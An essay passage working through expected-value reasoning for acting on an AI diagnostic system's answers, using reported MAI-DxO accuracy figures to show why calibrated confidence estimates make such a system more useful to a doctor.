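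Whether to guess depends on how bad a mistake would be. If the question is which bottle contains the cure, the doctor should act on the model's answer only if it is more than about 93 per cent likely to be right. A model that usually guesses when it doesn't know is dangerous here unless it also accurately reports how sure it is.

### A machine that orders tests

Microsoft has built a system, MAI-DxO, that faces something like the doctor's problem. It asks questions and orders tests before it reaches a diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study, published that month in *Science*, in which the system and a group of general physicians worked through simulated patients' cases in this way. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time and the physicians, who could use reference materials,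 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

Maximizing expected value also means ordering tests that are worth their cost. But diagnostic accuracy doesn't measure expected value, because it counts every wrong diagnosis as equally bad, whether the mistake would delay treatment of a rash or kill the patient.

Suppose one of the two risky drugs would cure John and the other would kill him, depending on his condition. If the machine's diagnosis has an 83 per cent chance of being right, acting on it has an expected value of 0.83 × 50 + 0.17 × (−100) = 24.5. If the physicians' diagnosis has a 36 per cent chance of being right, acting on it has an expected value of −46. The machine diagnoses far more accurately than the physicians, but the partial cure, which has a value of 40, is still better than acting on either diagnosis.

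An accurate estimate of its own confidence could make the machine much more useful. Suppose it correctly estimates that its diagnosis is 99 per cent likely to be right in 60 per cent of cases and 59 per cent likely in the rest, which gives 83 per cent overall. The doctor can then prescribe the indicated drug in the first group, where it is worth 48.5, and the partial cure in the second. Her average is 0.6 × 48.5 + 0.4 × 40 = 45.1. If the machine were just as accurate overall but didn't indicate which diagnoses were more reliable, she could do no better than give everyone the partial cure.
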